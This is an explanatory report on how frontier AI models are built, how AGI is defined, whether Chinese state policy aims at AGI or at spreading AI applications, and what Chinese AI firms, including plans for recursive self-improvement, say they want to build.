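# China's push toward frontier AI, and what a shift away from applications would mean for the AI race

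## What is the difference between building frontier AI and applying AI?

A frontier model is a general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) model at or near the highest capability of its time. "General-purpose" means that one model can translate a contract, write software and answer a chemistry question, whereas older AI systems did one job each. Companies in the United States and China build most of the leading models. For years the usual account was that the United States raced to build the most capable AI while China concentrated on applying existing AI in factories, hospitals and offices. Building AI and applying it draw on the same chips, engineers and electricity.

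### How a frontier model is made

A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, together with a procedure that uses them to turn an input into an output. A training procedure finds these numbers from examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), developers and data workers first collect the examples from across the internet, remove duplicates and harmful material, and put the rest into a standard format. This can take a great deal of labour.

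In the next stage, pre-training, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model predicts each token from the ones before it. When a prediction is wrong, the training procedure adjusts the model's weights slightly to improve it, repeating this over trillions of tokens. The result is a "base model", which has a lot of knowledge but does not yet follow instructions well. A pre-training run takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs), the specialised chips that do these calculations.

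The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its largest 2026 model on 33 trillion tokens, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026). The model has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for any one token. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, so the run needed roughly 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion, or about 10²⁵ operations. An Nvidia H800, a chip common in Chinese data centres, can in theory do nearly 10¹⁵ operations a second. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume that pre-training achieves 15 to 35 per cent of that peak. At 25 per cent, the run would take about 450,000 chip-days, or 45 days on 10,000 chips, though this estimate could be off by a factor of two or so.

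Post-training makes the base model useful. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on worked examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces many attempts at a task, each attempt is scored, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The scores may come from a person's preferences or an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. DeepSeek used both methods to train specialized models for mathematics, coding, instruction-following and work as an "agent" (a model that carries out tasks with software tools), then trained a single model to imitate them. Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation.

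According to Bengio and colleagues, pre-training needs a lot of data and compute (processing power), while post-training needs only a moderate amount of compute but a lot of labour, though artificial training data is reducing the labour. Skilled researchers also matter, because there is little theory to guide the work. *Olmo 3* (2025), a paper on an American model whose development is unusually well documented in public, reports that the developers had to run each post-training stage several times to find settings that worked, but that pre-training still took most of their chip time.

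Inference means running the finished model, for users or for research. Every question uses chip time and electricity, and "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, use more of both. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes pre-training as a large, infrequent expense and inference as a continuous one. The best disclosed figure for the electricity used by all this work combined is for an American company, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. It ran on about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) would supply roughly 1.5 million average American homes.

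Before the run that produces a released model, developers spend heavily on trial runs, failed ideas, generated data and models they never release. Denain and Wu, who work with the research organisation Epoch AI, could estimate the proportions because two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Final runs made up about 23 per cent of MiniMax's $141 million in research compute spending and 12 per cent of Z.ai's $216 million, against 10 per cent of OpenAI's $5 billion in 2024. The uncertainty on each share is wide, but all three companies spent most of the money on work other than the final runs. A figure such as the $5.6 million of chip time often given for DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model, therefore covers only the final run and excludes the research that led to it.

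When the model is ready, its developer can keep the weights private and sell access over the internet, or publish the weights for anyone to download and run. Models published this way, such as DeepSeek's V4, are called "open-weight". Users who download one don't need to do the pre-training themselves, but they still pay for inference. The developer can't withdraw the weights once people have downloaded them.

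### What counts as AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, in its loosest common sense, AI that can do most intellectual work at about human level. Superintelligence, which some Chinese firms write as ASI, means AI far more capable than humans at nearly all such work. Beyond that the agreement stops. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, go through eight definitions in use. Three kinds are enough to show the problem:

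- **Economic.** OpenAI's founding charter speaks of systems that can do "most economically valuable work" at or above human level.
- **Psychometric.** Hendrycks, Song, Szegedy and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, require a system to match a well-educated adult across ten cognitive domains, among them reasoning, memory and perception, on tests adapted from those that psychologists give to people.
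- **Learning efficiency.** The AI researcher François Chollet sets performance aside and asks how efficiently a system picks up a skill it has never met.

A hypothetical office system does most economically valuable work, including accounting, drafting contracts and writing software, as well as competent staff do, but retains nothing from one day to the next except notes that somebody feeds back to it each morning. It would be AGI on the economic definition. It would not meet the psychometric definition, which tests long-term memory, a critical weakness that Hendrycks and colleagues found in the models they examined. It may also fail Chollet's test if it needs thousands of attempts at an unfamiliar game that a person works out in ten minutes.

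Something like this happens with real systems. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, tested the claim that AGI has already arrived, since current systems outdo a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, against several families of definition. The claim held under a performance-based definition but not under psychometric or learning-efficiency definitions. Under the economic definition, it could not be judged without evidence that AI was actually replacing labour. A single author chose the definitions and did all the scoring, on evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the individual verdicts deserve little weight today, but it is harder to dispute that the answer depends on the definition. Forecasts also depend on it. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every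 task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. So when a Chinese executive or an American official says that AGI is the goal, or is near, the statement means little unless we know which definition they are using.

Sarma and colleagues also distinguish three stages. A capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, then enters widely used products, and then visibly changes an economy or a military balance. In American manufacturing, productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after its adoption. Software spreads much faster, so AI's effects may still lag adoption, but by far less time.

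### Two ways to use one stock of chips

An application focus prioritizes spreading existing AI through the economy over building more capable AI. A frontier push directs money, chips and talent first to building more capable general models.

An imaginary firm has 10,000 H800 chips and cannot get more. It wants to build a model on the scale of DeepSeek's V4, whose final training run takes about 450,000 chip-days by the estimate above. If final runs use 15 per cent of all research computing, a share between those of the two Chinese companies, the whole project needs about 3 million chip-days.

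| | Application focus | Frontier push |
|---|---|---|
| Chips serving customers | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Chips for research and training | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Time to the new model | about 4 years | about 1 year |

Under the frontier push, the firm has its model in a year but only 2,000 chips left for customers. DeepSeek's public service was roughly that size in early 2025, using about 1,800 chips on average, according to the company's system description as reproduced in Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*. Under the application focus, the firm can run a service more than four times as large. It can adapt models for hospitals and banks and earn money from them, but its own model would take four years to build and be out of date by the time it was finished. In practice, such a firm would give up on pre-training and download another developer's open-weight model. This is a sensible business,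 but it limits the firm to the capabilities of the models that other developers choose to publish.

Engineers' time, like chips, has to be divided between the two, since someone who is fitting a model to a hospital's records is not designing the next one. Firms do have some flexibility with chips. DeepSeek used all the chips in its inference system to serve users during the busy daytime hours and moved some of them to research and training at night. The two uses are of comparable size even at a company as committed to the frontier as OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and training compute in 2024 and $1.8 billion on inference, relying on investor documents that partly projected the year's last quarter; by 2025 the split was roughly even. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* gives a theoretical reason to expect roughly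 this balance. A developer can to some extent improve answers with either more training or more computing per answer, so it makes little sense to neglect one for the other. The two uses were also similar in size for DeepSeek-V3. According to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, the company trained it on 2,048 H800s, only slightly more chips than the public service later kept busy on average.

The two strategies are less opposed than the table makes them look, because each can support the other. Revenue from applications can help fund research, though by less than total sales suggest. Epoch AI estimates that between August and December 2025, OpenAI took in about $6 billion and spent about $4 billion on the compute that served its users. The remaining $2 billion had to cover other running costs before any of it could pay for research. Developers also study user feedback and failures after release and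 correct the problems by further fine-tuning, and a company with few customers sees fewer failures. A model that writes good code also speeds up the engineers building its successor, and it can generate training data for that successor.

Frontier AI also helps applications. A developer can distil a large model into a small one that is cheap enough for everyday use. Singer and Sheehan (2025) of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, point out in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* that no Chinese province could afford to train its own frontier model, but each can use an open-weight one to build local applications at a fraction of the cost. On this view, a country that wants AI used widely has a reason to want at least a few firms near the frontier.

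The mutual support is stronger when money can buy more chips. An American company with rising sales can rent another data centre, but American export controls restrict the sale of advanced chips to China. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) describes Chinese companies rationing computing power by running fewer and smaller training and deployment jobs at any one time. For a firm in that position, the example's assumption of a fixed stock of chips is fairly realistic. Its profits can pay for better engineers and more data, but to give research more chips, it may still have to take them from the service that earned the profits.

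### Who decides and who builds

No single decision-maker allocates every chip in China, so the government and companies can lean towards different strategies at the same time. *China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) summarises their roles with an official slogan: "The government builds the stage, enterprises put on the show". The state plans power stations and data-centre clusters together, guarantees demand for Chinese-made chips and pays to train specialists, and companies compete using what it provides.

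The Politburo, about two dozen senior Communist Party leaders under Xi Jinping, sets China's political direction. The State Council, China's cabinet, turns that direction into national programmes, including AI Plus, its August 2025 plan for using AI across the economy and society. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (the industry ministry) oversees manufacturing, telecommunications and the software industry. The Cyberspace Administration of China regulates online content, and companies file their generative AI services with it.

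The developers include DeepSeek, a start-up that came out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, and Moonshot AI, a start-up known for its Kimi models. Zhipu, which is called Z.ai in the stock-exchange filings, grew out of Tsinghua University in Beijing and makes the GLM models. Alibaba, the online retail and cloud-computing group, develops the Qwen models. ByteDance, which created TikTok and its Chinese counterpart Douyin, makes the Doubao models and assistant. Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, makes the Hunyuan models.

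## Has the Chinese state made AGI a goal?

None of China's main AI policy documents from 2017 to October 2026 gives AGI a date, a budget or a measurable target. In several of them, Beijing tells officials and companies to work on more general AI, and the Five-Year Plan of March 2026 contains a term often translated as AGI. Analysts who know these texts well still disagree about whether AGI is already central to Beijing's strategy or a minor part of a campaign to spread the use of today's AI.

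### From the 2017 plan to AI Plus

The State Council issued its New Generation AI Development Plan in July 2017. According to MacroPolo's *ChinAI Archive*, the plan called for China to keep pace with the leading AI countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs in basic theory by 2025 and become the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. It also set targets for the core AI industry's output of 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and more than 1 trillion by 2030. The industry seems to have reached the 2030 target five years early. *国务院常务会议解读｜国务院常务会议部署人工智能发展有关工作* (Wei, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, puts its size at more than 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, though the two figures may not count the same things. A country can meet such a target by selling a lot of ordinary AI, so meeting it is weak evidence of capability.

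The plan's research agenda is more suggestive. It includes "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory", in Johnson's translation in the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*. Johnson considers this the point where AGI enters Chinese policy.

Xi Jinping has spoken about AI at two of the Politburo's single-subject study sessions. In October 2018 he urged scientists to venture into the "uncharted zones" of the AI frontier and called AI a strategic lever in global technological competition. In April 2025, a few months after DeepSeek released its R1 model, he asked for advances in basic theory, software and hardware under China's own control, and close ties between AI research and industry. Johnson calls the 2025 speech a "tacit endorsement" of AGI, though Xi did not name it.

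The Politburo used the term "artificial general intelligence" in April 2023, as Sinolytics' *Chasing artificial general intelligence* (2025) records. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a newsletter from the Beijing-based AI safety organisation Concordia AI, places this brief mention at a study session. That seems to be a mistake, because the official list of study sessions, People's Daily Online's *二十届中央政治局集体学习*, shows none that month and none on AI that year. The mention must have come at an ordinary meeting, as one item on a wider agenda.

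Local governments have used the term much more freely. In May 2023, weeks after the Politburo's mention, the city of Beijing issued measures for promoting "general artificial intelligence". According to Johnson, the city would pool computing power from several cloud providers, build open training datasets and pay for research on large-model algorithms. It would also explore "new paths" to general AI through robots and systems modelled on the brain. Anhui province adopted a three-year action plan for general AI and co-hosted a national competition with more than 300 teams. Some winners could receive millions of dollars in subsidies if they moved their projects to the province. Shanghai followed in April 2025 with a programme that divided the field into embodied, scientific, spatial, group and brain-inspired intelligence. These measures provided public money and computing power in the name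 of general AI, but much of the support went to large models and to uses such as medicine and finance.

The next national programme aimed to spread the use of AI. In its AI Plus Opinions of August 2025, the State Council (2025) named six fields where AI should be applied: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. New smart devices and AI agents should reach a "penetration rate" above 70 per cent by 2027 and above 90 per cent by 2030. By 2035 China should have fully entered the stage of an "intelligent economy" and "smart society". Model research appears further down, among the supporting measures, where the State Council calls for new model architectures, more efficient training and faster progress on very large computing clusters.

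Johnson argues that by setting targets for agents, the Opinions in effect made "applied AGI" a benchmark of national modernisation. This stretches the text, because a phone with an AI assistant would presumably count towards the 90 per cent target even if the assistant could not do most economically valuable work, the test for AGI in OpenAI's charter.

### The Five-Year Plan's half-sentence

In March 2026, China published its 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets national priorities for 2026 to 2030. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, writing in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), counts 52 mentions of AI in the plan, up from six in the 2021 plan. The clause on general AI is in a chapter on computing power, algorithms and data. According to EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, the state will encourage innovation in several technologies, including agents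 and robots, "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI". The next sentence is about developing general-purpose language models alongside industry-specific ones, with "high-value application scenarios" driving improvement.

Elsewhere, the plan lists frontier science projects. The AI entry covers chips, basic software, model design, and research on how models reach their decisions. A separate entry on brain science includes a promise to build a "brain-inspired general intelligence system", in the same sentence as new treatments for brain diseases. The next chapter is entirely about applications and includes a long box on AI Plus.

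The plan that introduced the general AI clause also moved the overall emphasis towards applications. Concordia AI points out that the previous plan treated AI mainly as a field of frontier science, whereas this one is organised around productive use.

### One term, two translations

The Chinese term in the plan is 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*). The last four characters are the ordinary word for artificial intelligence, and *tongyong* means "general" or "general-purpose". The English "artificial general intelligence" suggests a machine with a general mind, but the Chinese term can equally mean AI with many uses. Johanna Costigan, an independent writer, argues for the second meaning in the DigiChina forum. She says "general-purpose" describes what the tool is for, while American definitions of AGI usually compare a system with human intelligence.

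Chinese usage gives her some support, since two sources must have meant existing technology when they wrote about *tongyong* AI. China Electronics News (2024), a trade newspaper, wrote that AI had already entered a stage of *tongyong* AI "represented by large models". In a report by CCID (2025) on the *tongyong* AI industry, the state electronics research institute supported its account with sales figures for today's language models.

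Other state-backed institutions clearly use the term in the stronger sense. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) opened in 2020 with support from the city and national ministries. Johnson says its task is to build agents with core human cognitive abilities. BIGAI's 2026 brochure *迈向通用人工智能* ("Towards general AI") describes a state key laboratory that the institute runs with Peking University. It also describes Tong Tong, an AI "little girl" presented in 2024 as the world's first general intelligent agent and mentioned in the Beijing city government's annual work report.

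The choice of translation changes some documents a good deal:

| Document | If the term means AGI | If it means general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| Development plan, 2017 | The theory of AGI is a research target | The theory of models that do many tasks is a research target |
| Politburo, April 2023 | The leadership took up AGI within months of ChatGPT's release | The leadership took note of models like ChatGPT |
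| Beijing and Anhui measures, 2023 | Local governments subsidise a search for AGI | Local governments subsidise large models and their uses |
| Shanghai programme, April 2025 | The city backs five routes to AGI | The city backs five branches of a broad AI industry |
| Five-Year Plan, March 2026 | The state will look for ways to reach AGI | The state will look for ways to develop general-purpose AI |

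The meaning of Xi's 2018 and 2025 speeches and the AI Plus Opinions is the same either way, because their argument does not depend on the term.

The 2026 clause probably refers to something beyond today's models, though the plan does not specify how far beyond. The next sentence of the plan refers to general-purpose language models under a different name, and the drafters would hardly have needed both terms if general AI simply meant those models. The phrase "pathways towards general AI" also suggests something that does not exist yet, but this is weaker evidence because the Chinese text, reproduced in the forum discussion *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, has no word for "towards". A more literal translation is "explore general AI development paths", which could also apply to a technology that already exists.

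The same ambiguity weakens part of Johnson's case. He says AGI had reached the core of industrial strategy by mid-2025, and his evidence is a meeting at which the industry ministry told officials to coordinate "general large models" with industry-specific ones. General large models are products such as Alibaba's Qwen, and a ministry can want them in factories without having any view about AGI.

Experts disagree about when AGI entered national policy. Johnson dates it to 2017. Concordia AI considers the 2026 clause the first mention of AGI in a major national document since the Politburo mentioned it in 2023. Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* calls the clause the first explicit reference to AGI in any such document.

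### What Beijing has said since

The Government Work Report, which sets priorities for a single year, came out alongside the Five-Year Plan and did not mention AGI. Costigan infers that officials see AGI as a long-term interest that is not urgent enough to be an annual priority.

The strongest support for frontier work since then came from a State Council meeting on 29 June 2026. The meeting called for faster construction of very large computing clusters and, Wei reports, for helping companies do basic research and "frontier exploration". It also called for a deeper AI Plus programme and faster commercial use.

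Later statements put more emphasis on applications again. On 30 July the Politburo discussed the economy for the rest of the year and called for AI Plus, new forms of "intelligent economy" and better AI governance, according to People's Daily's *此行间·下半年经济工作部署提到人工智能，有何深意？* (2026). A Politburo study session on the armed forces at about the same time also concerned applications. EFE's *Presidente de China insta al Ejército a acelerar el uso militar* reports that Xi asked the armed forces to speed up the military use of AI and unmanned systems.

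On 16 October the State Council heard a progress report on AI Plus. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国国常会：加强风险研判评估 守牢AI安全底线* quotes the meeting as calling for practical applications to "pull" technical innovation along, which is close to a definition of the application focus. Two documents followed within a week. One, from the general offices of the Party and the State Council, says that companies should normally lead state research projects with a clear industrial use, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】中辦、國辦：全面實施「人工智能+」行動，推動人工智能全方位賦能千行百業* (2026). The other limits the campaign to spread AI by telling officials to control the pace of adoption in labour-intensive industries so that fewer people lose their jobs, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】國務院：加快開發AI領域新職業，減緩AI應用就業替代影響* (2026).

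On 16 October the commerce ministry also proposed export restrictions on 23 AI technologies, including some for large models, agents and computing clusters, and required exporters to register them immediately. Technologies already public through open-source release or academic papers are exempt. The ministry's stated reason was that the listed technologies could help someone attack critical infrastructure or defence systems. The list suggests that the government sees AI as more than a productivity tool to spread through the economy, but it doesn't show that the government is aiming for AGI.

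Beijing has not adopted the American vocabulary either. After Xi's visit to the United States in September, Washington used the term "superintelligence" to describe the talks. Global Times' *Chinese FM comments on US' use of 'superintelligence' instead of 'artificial intelligence'* shows that China's foreign ministry said it respected the American side's phrase and continued to refer to artificial intelligence.

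None of these statements sets AGI as a goal. This set of statements does not include the decisions of the Central Committee's Fifth Plenum or a November article in the Party journal *Qiushi*. *全国政协十四届常委会第十九次会议开幕* (Jiang, 2026) reports that a national advisory body met on 3 November to study the plenum's decisions.

### How far the analysts really disagree

Johnson accepts that Beijing wants AI throughout the economy, but he argues that diffusion and frontier research are two pillars of one strategy, in which applications bring growth and political legitimacy while breakthroughs bring control over the most important technology. His best evidence is the continuity from 2017 to 2025 and the institutions the state has built, such as BIGAI. He also quotes Alibaba's chief executive, who calls AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal, but a company's goals do not commit the state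 to pursuing them.

Three analysts think China's plan is diffusion, the spread of AI through the economy. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a committee of the US Congress in April 2026 that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI". In *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D* (2026), he says they are using AI to strengthen many industries, and he notes that a shortage of chips and capital also pushes China toward diffusion. Rebecca Arcesati of the German think tank MERICS, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, expects diffusion and self-reliance to be the two main themes of the five-year period. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, in *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, notes that the AI Plus Opinions do not cite AGI as the force that will transform the economy.

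Trivium China and Concordia AI both read the 2026 clause as real but cautious. Trivium says the word "exploring" suggests that Beijing doubts whether scaling up today's kind of model is the only route to more general AI, and perhaps that it does not want to tie national strategy to a contested idea. Concordia AI does not think the clause implies a near-term timetable. It adds that the state's support for industry models and robotics shows that it is unwilling to rely entirely on scaling up large models.

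These positions are closer than their headlines suggest. All sides agree that the state supports advanced general-purpose models, but they disagree about whether it wants them to benefit the economy or as steps towards human-level AI. A government could fund the same laboratory for either reason, so its intentions are hard to infer from policy texts alone.

### What money, chips and targets show

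If AGI were the state's main goal, it would likely budget large sums for training frontier models, direct the best chips to a few laboratories, and promote officials for advances in capability. If its focus were applications, it would likely fund adoption, spread computing power widely, and judge officials by how many people and firms use AI. If the cautious reading is right, most resources should go to applications, with some set aside for open-ended research.

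Known state funding mostly fits the second and third pictures. Chan names robotics and other "embodied AI" as a key target of a new $138 billion national venture capital fund. Trivium reports that AI-powered devices will qualify for consumer subsidies. Arcesati cites a press report of up to 500 billion yuan in extra subsidies for the chip industry. Charles Sun of Yale, in the DigiChina forum, describes a proposed 20 per cent price advantage for domestic products in public procurement and says that some data centres with Chinese chips reportedly pay up to 50 per cent less for power. No comparable budget for training a frontier model is publicly known. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because cheaper chips and power also help frontier developers, and the state can also invest in those developers directly.

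Official emphasis may not decide where the industry grows. In 2025 the segment that makes models and software frameworks grew by 189 per cent, compared with 40 per cent for the industry as a whole, according to the official estimates in VOV's *Trung Quốc đẩy mạnh chiến lược "Trí tuệ nhân tạo+"* (2026). Applications still accounted for 55 per cent of the total.

China's plans for computing power support both wide use of AI and frontier development. The Five-Year Plan calls for computing power that is "accessible" to all and cheaper for small firms, with national scheduling to match users to idle machines. But it also calls for feasibility studies on very large clusters, and by June the State Council wanted them built faster. Clusters of that size matter most for large training runs, so this is the clearest sign since March of rising interest in the frontier. Who will get to use them is crucial,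 but no public document settles it. Arcesati sees a policy of allowing some foreign chips for the most demanding work while Chinese chips take over elsewhere, which would suit either aim.

The targets set for officials are the clearest evidence of whether the state has made AGI a goal. China's national plans usually leave the details to others. In what Sheehan calls "call and response", the central government signals that a technology matters, and local officials compete to act on it. After the 2017 plan, one development zone in Nanjing put 8 billion yuan into an AI investment fund, and a police district in Beijing bought AI software to track people on camera. The AGI measures of 2023 look like the same process, since the city of Beijing issued its measures within weeks of the Politburo mentioning AGI, and Anhui issued its own the same year.

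The response in 2026 has been different, at least in the one large plan that shows it clearly. Chongqing, a south-western municipality that ranks as a province, adopted its AI plan on 31 July 2026, four months after the general AI clause. The Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市"十五五"人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026) sets 2030 targets of more than 250 billion yuan for the core AI industry and a penetration rate above 90 per cent for AI devices and agents. It also includes breakthroughs in key technologies as an aim, but its overall goals give no figure for them. Johnson expected Beijing to set firmer targets for computing power, model capability and the use of agents, whereas Chongqing's figures are for the industry's size and for adoption.

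Nobody Sheehan asked could say for certain whether the 70 and 90 per cent adoption targets apply to the whole economy or only to the six fields, and he thinks they are close to impossible to reach. Arcesati treats them as signals about where to direct effort. 24 Chasa's *Потребителите на генеративна изкуствена интелигентност в Китай надхвърлят 700 милиона души* (2026) reports an official survey which found that more than 700 million people in China, over half the population, used generative AI in the first half of 2026, but the targets concern devices and agents rather than people. Local governments also have less to spend than they did after 2017. Sheehan cites figures that put government revenue at about 19 per cent of GDP in 2025, down from about 25 per cent ten years earlier. Under those conditions, local governments will probably spend little in response to a signal as weak as half a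 sentence on general AI.

This evidence best supports the views of Trivium and Concordia AI. Chan's denial is too categorical, because the state funds BIGAI and put general AI into its Five-Year Plan. Johnson is right that frontier research has official backing, but "central" is too strong for an aim that so far has no public target.

### Could the public plans be a cover?

All of this relies on what Beijing publishes. Sheehan reports that Julian Gewirtz has asked whether the public focus on applications might hide a real focus on AGI. Sheehan accepts that nobody can rule this out from open sources. But he says AI Plus will be the Party's biggest effort to mobilise money, chips, talent and officials' attention. These are all scarce, he argues, so directing them at applications would leave less for AGI if that were the real goal.

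The reply is a good answer to the idea that the whole campaign is a decoy. Call and response depends on officials and investors believing the state's signals, so a false signal would misdirect thousands of them. A state hiding its interest in AGI would also be unlikely to write general AI into its Five-Year Plan. The reply is weaker against the possibility of a small secret programme, which would need a few good laboratories but no national campaign.

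A rough calculation suggests how small a programme would have to be to stay hidden. By the estimate given earlier, the final training run of DeepSeek's V4 would have used about 10,000 H800 chips for 45 days. Chan reports that Huawei and Cambricon, the two main Chinese designers of AI chips, planned to produce a combined 1.25 million or so processors in 2026. Even if it took five of those to replace one H800, a programme on the scale of V4 would need 50,000, or 4 per cent of the planned output. The state could set aside that many without outsiders noticing. Matching the American data centres that Chan describes, which hold hundreds of thousands of more powerful chips, would take a large part of the year's supply, and the companies that had ordered those chips would notice.

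## What do Chinese AI firms want to build, and who pays?

Chinese companies talk about AGI much more freely than their government does. Between September 2025 and July 2026, senior figures at Alibaba, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu named it as a goal, and so did DeepSeek's founder, according to a leaked transcript. They did not all mean the same thing by it, and some were speaking to customers, others to staff, officials or investors.

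### What the founders say

Wu Yongming, Alibaba's chief executive, made the most ambitious claims. At the company's cloud conference in September 2025, he called AGI a certainty, but only a starting point on the way to superintelligence. He described three stages in which AI first learns from people, then acts on their behalf, and finally improves itself until it surpasses them. He was also promoting Alibaba's cloud business, which rents out the computing power that large models need. In the same speech, he presented these models as the next operating system.

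In a letter to staff at the end of 2025, which reached the Chinese press, Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, said he wanted the company to overtake Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude models, and become a world-leading AGI company. He also said Moonshot was in no hurry to list on a stock exchange.

Yang spoke on 10 January 2026 at AGI-Next, a summit in Beijing that Tsinghua University and Zhipu hosted days after Zhipu went public. ChinaTalk published a translation of the discussion in *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*. Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder and chief scientist, said AGI needs long investment and brings no quick wins. He said his laboratory had been doing well in two other fields but stopped work on both in 2019 to concentrate on large models.

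Yao Shunyu, who had left OpenAI for Tencent, thought Chinese researchers could work out most things within months once somebody else had shown they were possible. But he thought few would take on long-term memory or continual learning (a model's ability to keep learning after its release), because nobody knows how to solve them. Lin Junyang, who led Alibaba's Qwen models at the time, saw a real but not very large chance that China would innovate more as people became more willing to take risks.

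The statements were bolder by the summer. In June, Yao, now Tencent's chief AI scientist, said he wanted to establish "a long-term AGI organisation" in China. According to NDTV, he also suggested that China's advantage may lie in smaller, cheaper models that handle everyday tasks reliably, which is closer to an application focus. In July, Tang told Zhipu's staff in a memo that the company would put AGI ahead of short-term sales. The Standard's *Zhipu AI pivots to AGI with "Touch High Plan"* quotes him as writing, "Anything short of the summit is failure."

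The fullest statement of a Chinese AI firm's aims is attributed to DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, at a four-hour meeting with investors in the company's first outside funding round. Momentum Asia's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting* gives part of it in English. Liang says DeepSeek's models should first be useful to DeepSeek itself, because a model that speeds up the company's own research is the fastest route to AGI. He puts coding agents next and says products for finance or medicine can wait. Selling access to its models is a fallback that could support the company if technical progress stopped. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, an analysis of the leaked minutes, adds that DeepSeek considered closing its consumer products in 2025 and that the dangers of AGI never came up at the meeting.

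Liang has not confirmed the transcript, which leaked in July, but the gist is probably right, though the exact wording is less certain. The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* had already described the same priorities in June. Bloomberg, which had not verified the transcript either, reported that Liang suspended the next funding round partly because he was frustrated by online reports about his remarks (*DeepSeek suspends fundraising after founder's alleged US-China AI comments go viral*, The Business Times).

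For Chinese laboratories, AGI may be a more ordinary goal than the term suggests. Alvin Wang Graylin of the Asia Society, an American policy organisation, attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, written with Triolo and colleagues, he says the laboratories define AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term goal among several. This definition is close to the one in OpenAI's charter. It also narrows the gap between frontier research and applications, because a company could sell a system that can do human work. Some ambitions, such as Wu's superintelligence, go well beyond this definition, and Graylin was summarising conversations at only one conference.

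### Plans for self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that makes the next AI systems better. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reports that Luo Fuli, who leads the development of Xiaomi's MiMo models, told policymakers and investors in March 2026 that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend in AI over the next year.

Zhipu has the most specific plan. It raised 33.5 billion yuan (about $5 billion) in September and set aside 60 per cent for recursive self-improvement, according to 凤凰网's *唐杰发文：智谱实现了RSI的最小循环* (2026). The next GLM model will train in environments that the previous one built. There are three parts to this:

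- **Data.** Models generate and check training data, and people inspect samples.
- **Environments.** Agents turn real-world tasks into exercises, write the automatic checks and confirm that each task has a solution.
- **Infrastructure.** The model helps to rewrite the software that trains and runs it.

Tang's July memo listed four research aims, including "fully self training", in which AI systems create new knowledge by playing against one another.

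On the third part, Zhipu reports that in two weeks GLM-5.3-Flash tripled the throughput (the amount of work done in a given time) of the system that serves it to users, on a cluster of more than 100,000 Chinese-made accelerators. An agent found that two operations that should have overlapped were running one after the other, and fixing this cut an overhead from more than 30 per cent to less than 1 per cent. An open-source project has since adopted another fix, for a rounding error that grew with the length of the text, so outsiders can check at least that part of the claim.

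The threefold gain is less impressive than it sounds, because Zhipu was running a full commercial service on Chinese accelerators for the first time, with immature software and poor documentation. Large improvements are easier to find in such a system than in a mature one. Faster serving does not make a model more capable, though it can free chips for research. People still set the goals, built the tests and reviewed every high-risk change. Tang himself said Zhipu was still far from recursive self-improvement and had only the smallest version of the loop.

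Similar caution applies to Zhipu's report in April that GLM-5.1 had worked on a database program for more than 600 rounds and made it about six times faster than the previous best. The previous best came from a test limited to 50 rounds, whereas GLM-5.1 had unlimited attempts. In a test of speeding up machine-learning code on GPUs, GLM-5.1 achieved a 3.6-fold gain, compared with 4.2-fold for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Zhipu ran all these tests itself, as The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.1 can rethink its own coding strategy* points out.

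MiniMax made a comparable claim in March, saying its M2.7 model could handle 30 to 50 per cent of one of its research teams' workflow. Liang told investors that AI was already very useful in DeepSeek's research, but only alongside people. He wants to solve continual learning first, but said nobody had found a method that really works. Tencent has been vaguer. In January, Yao described continual learning as a problem that Chinese researchers tend to avoid.

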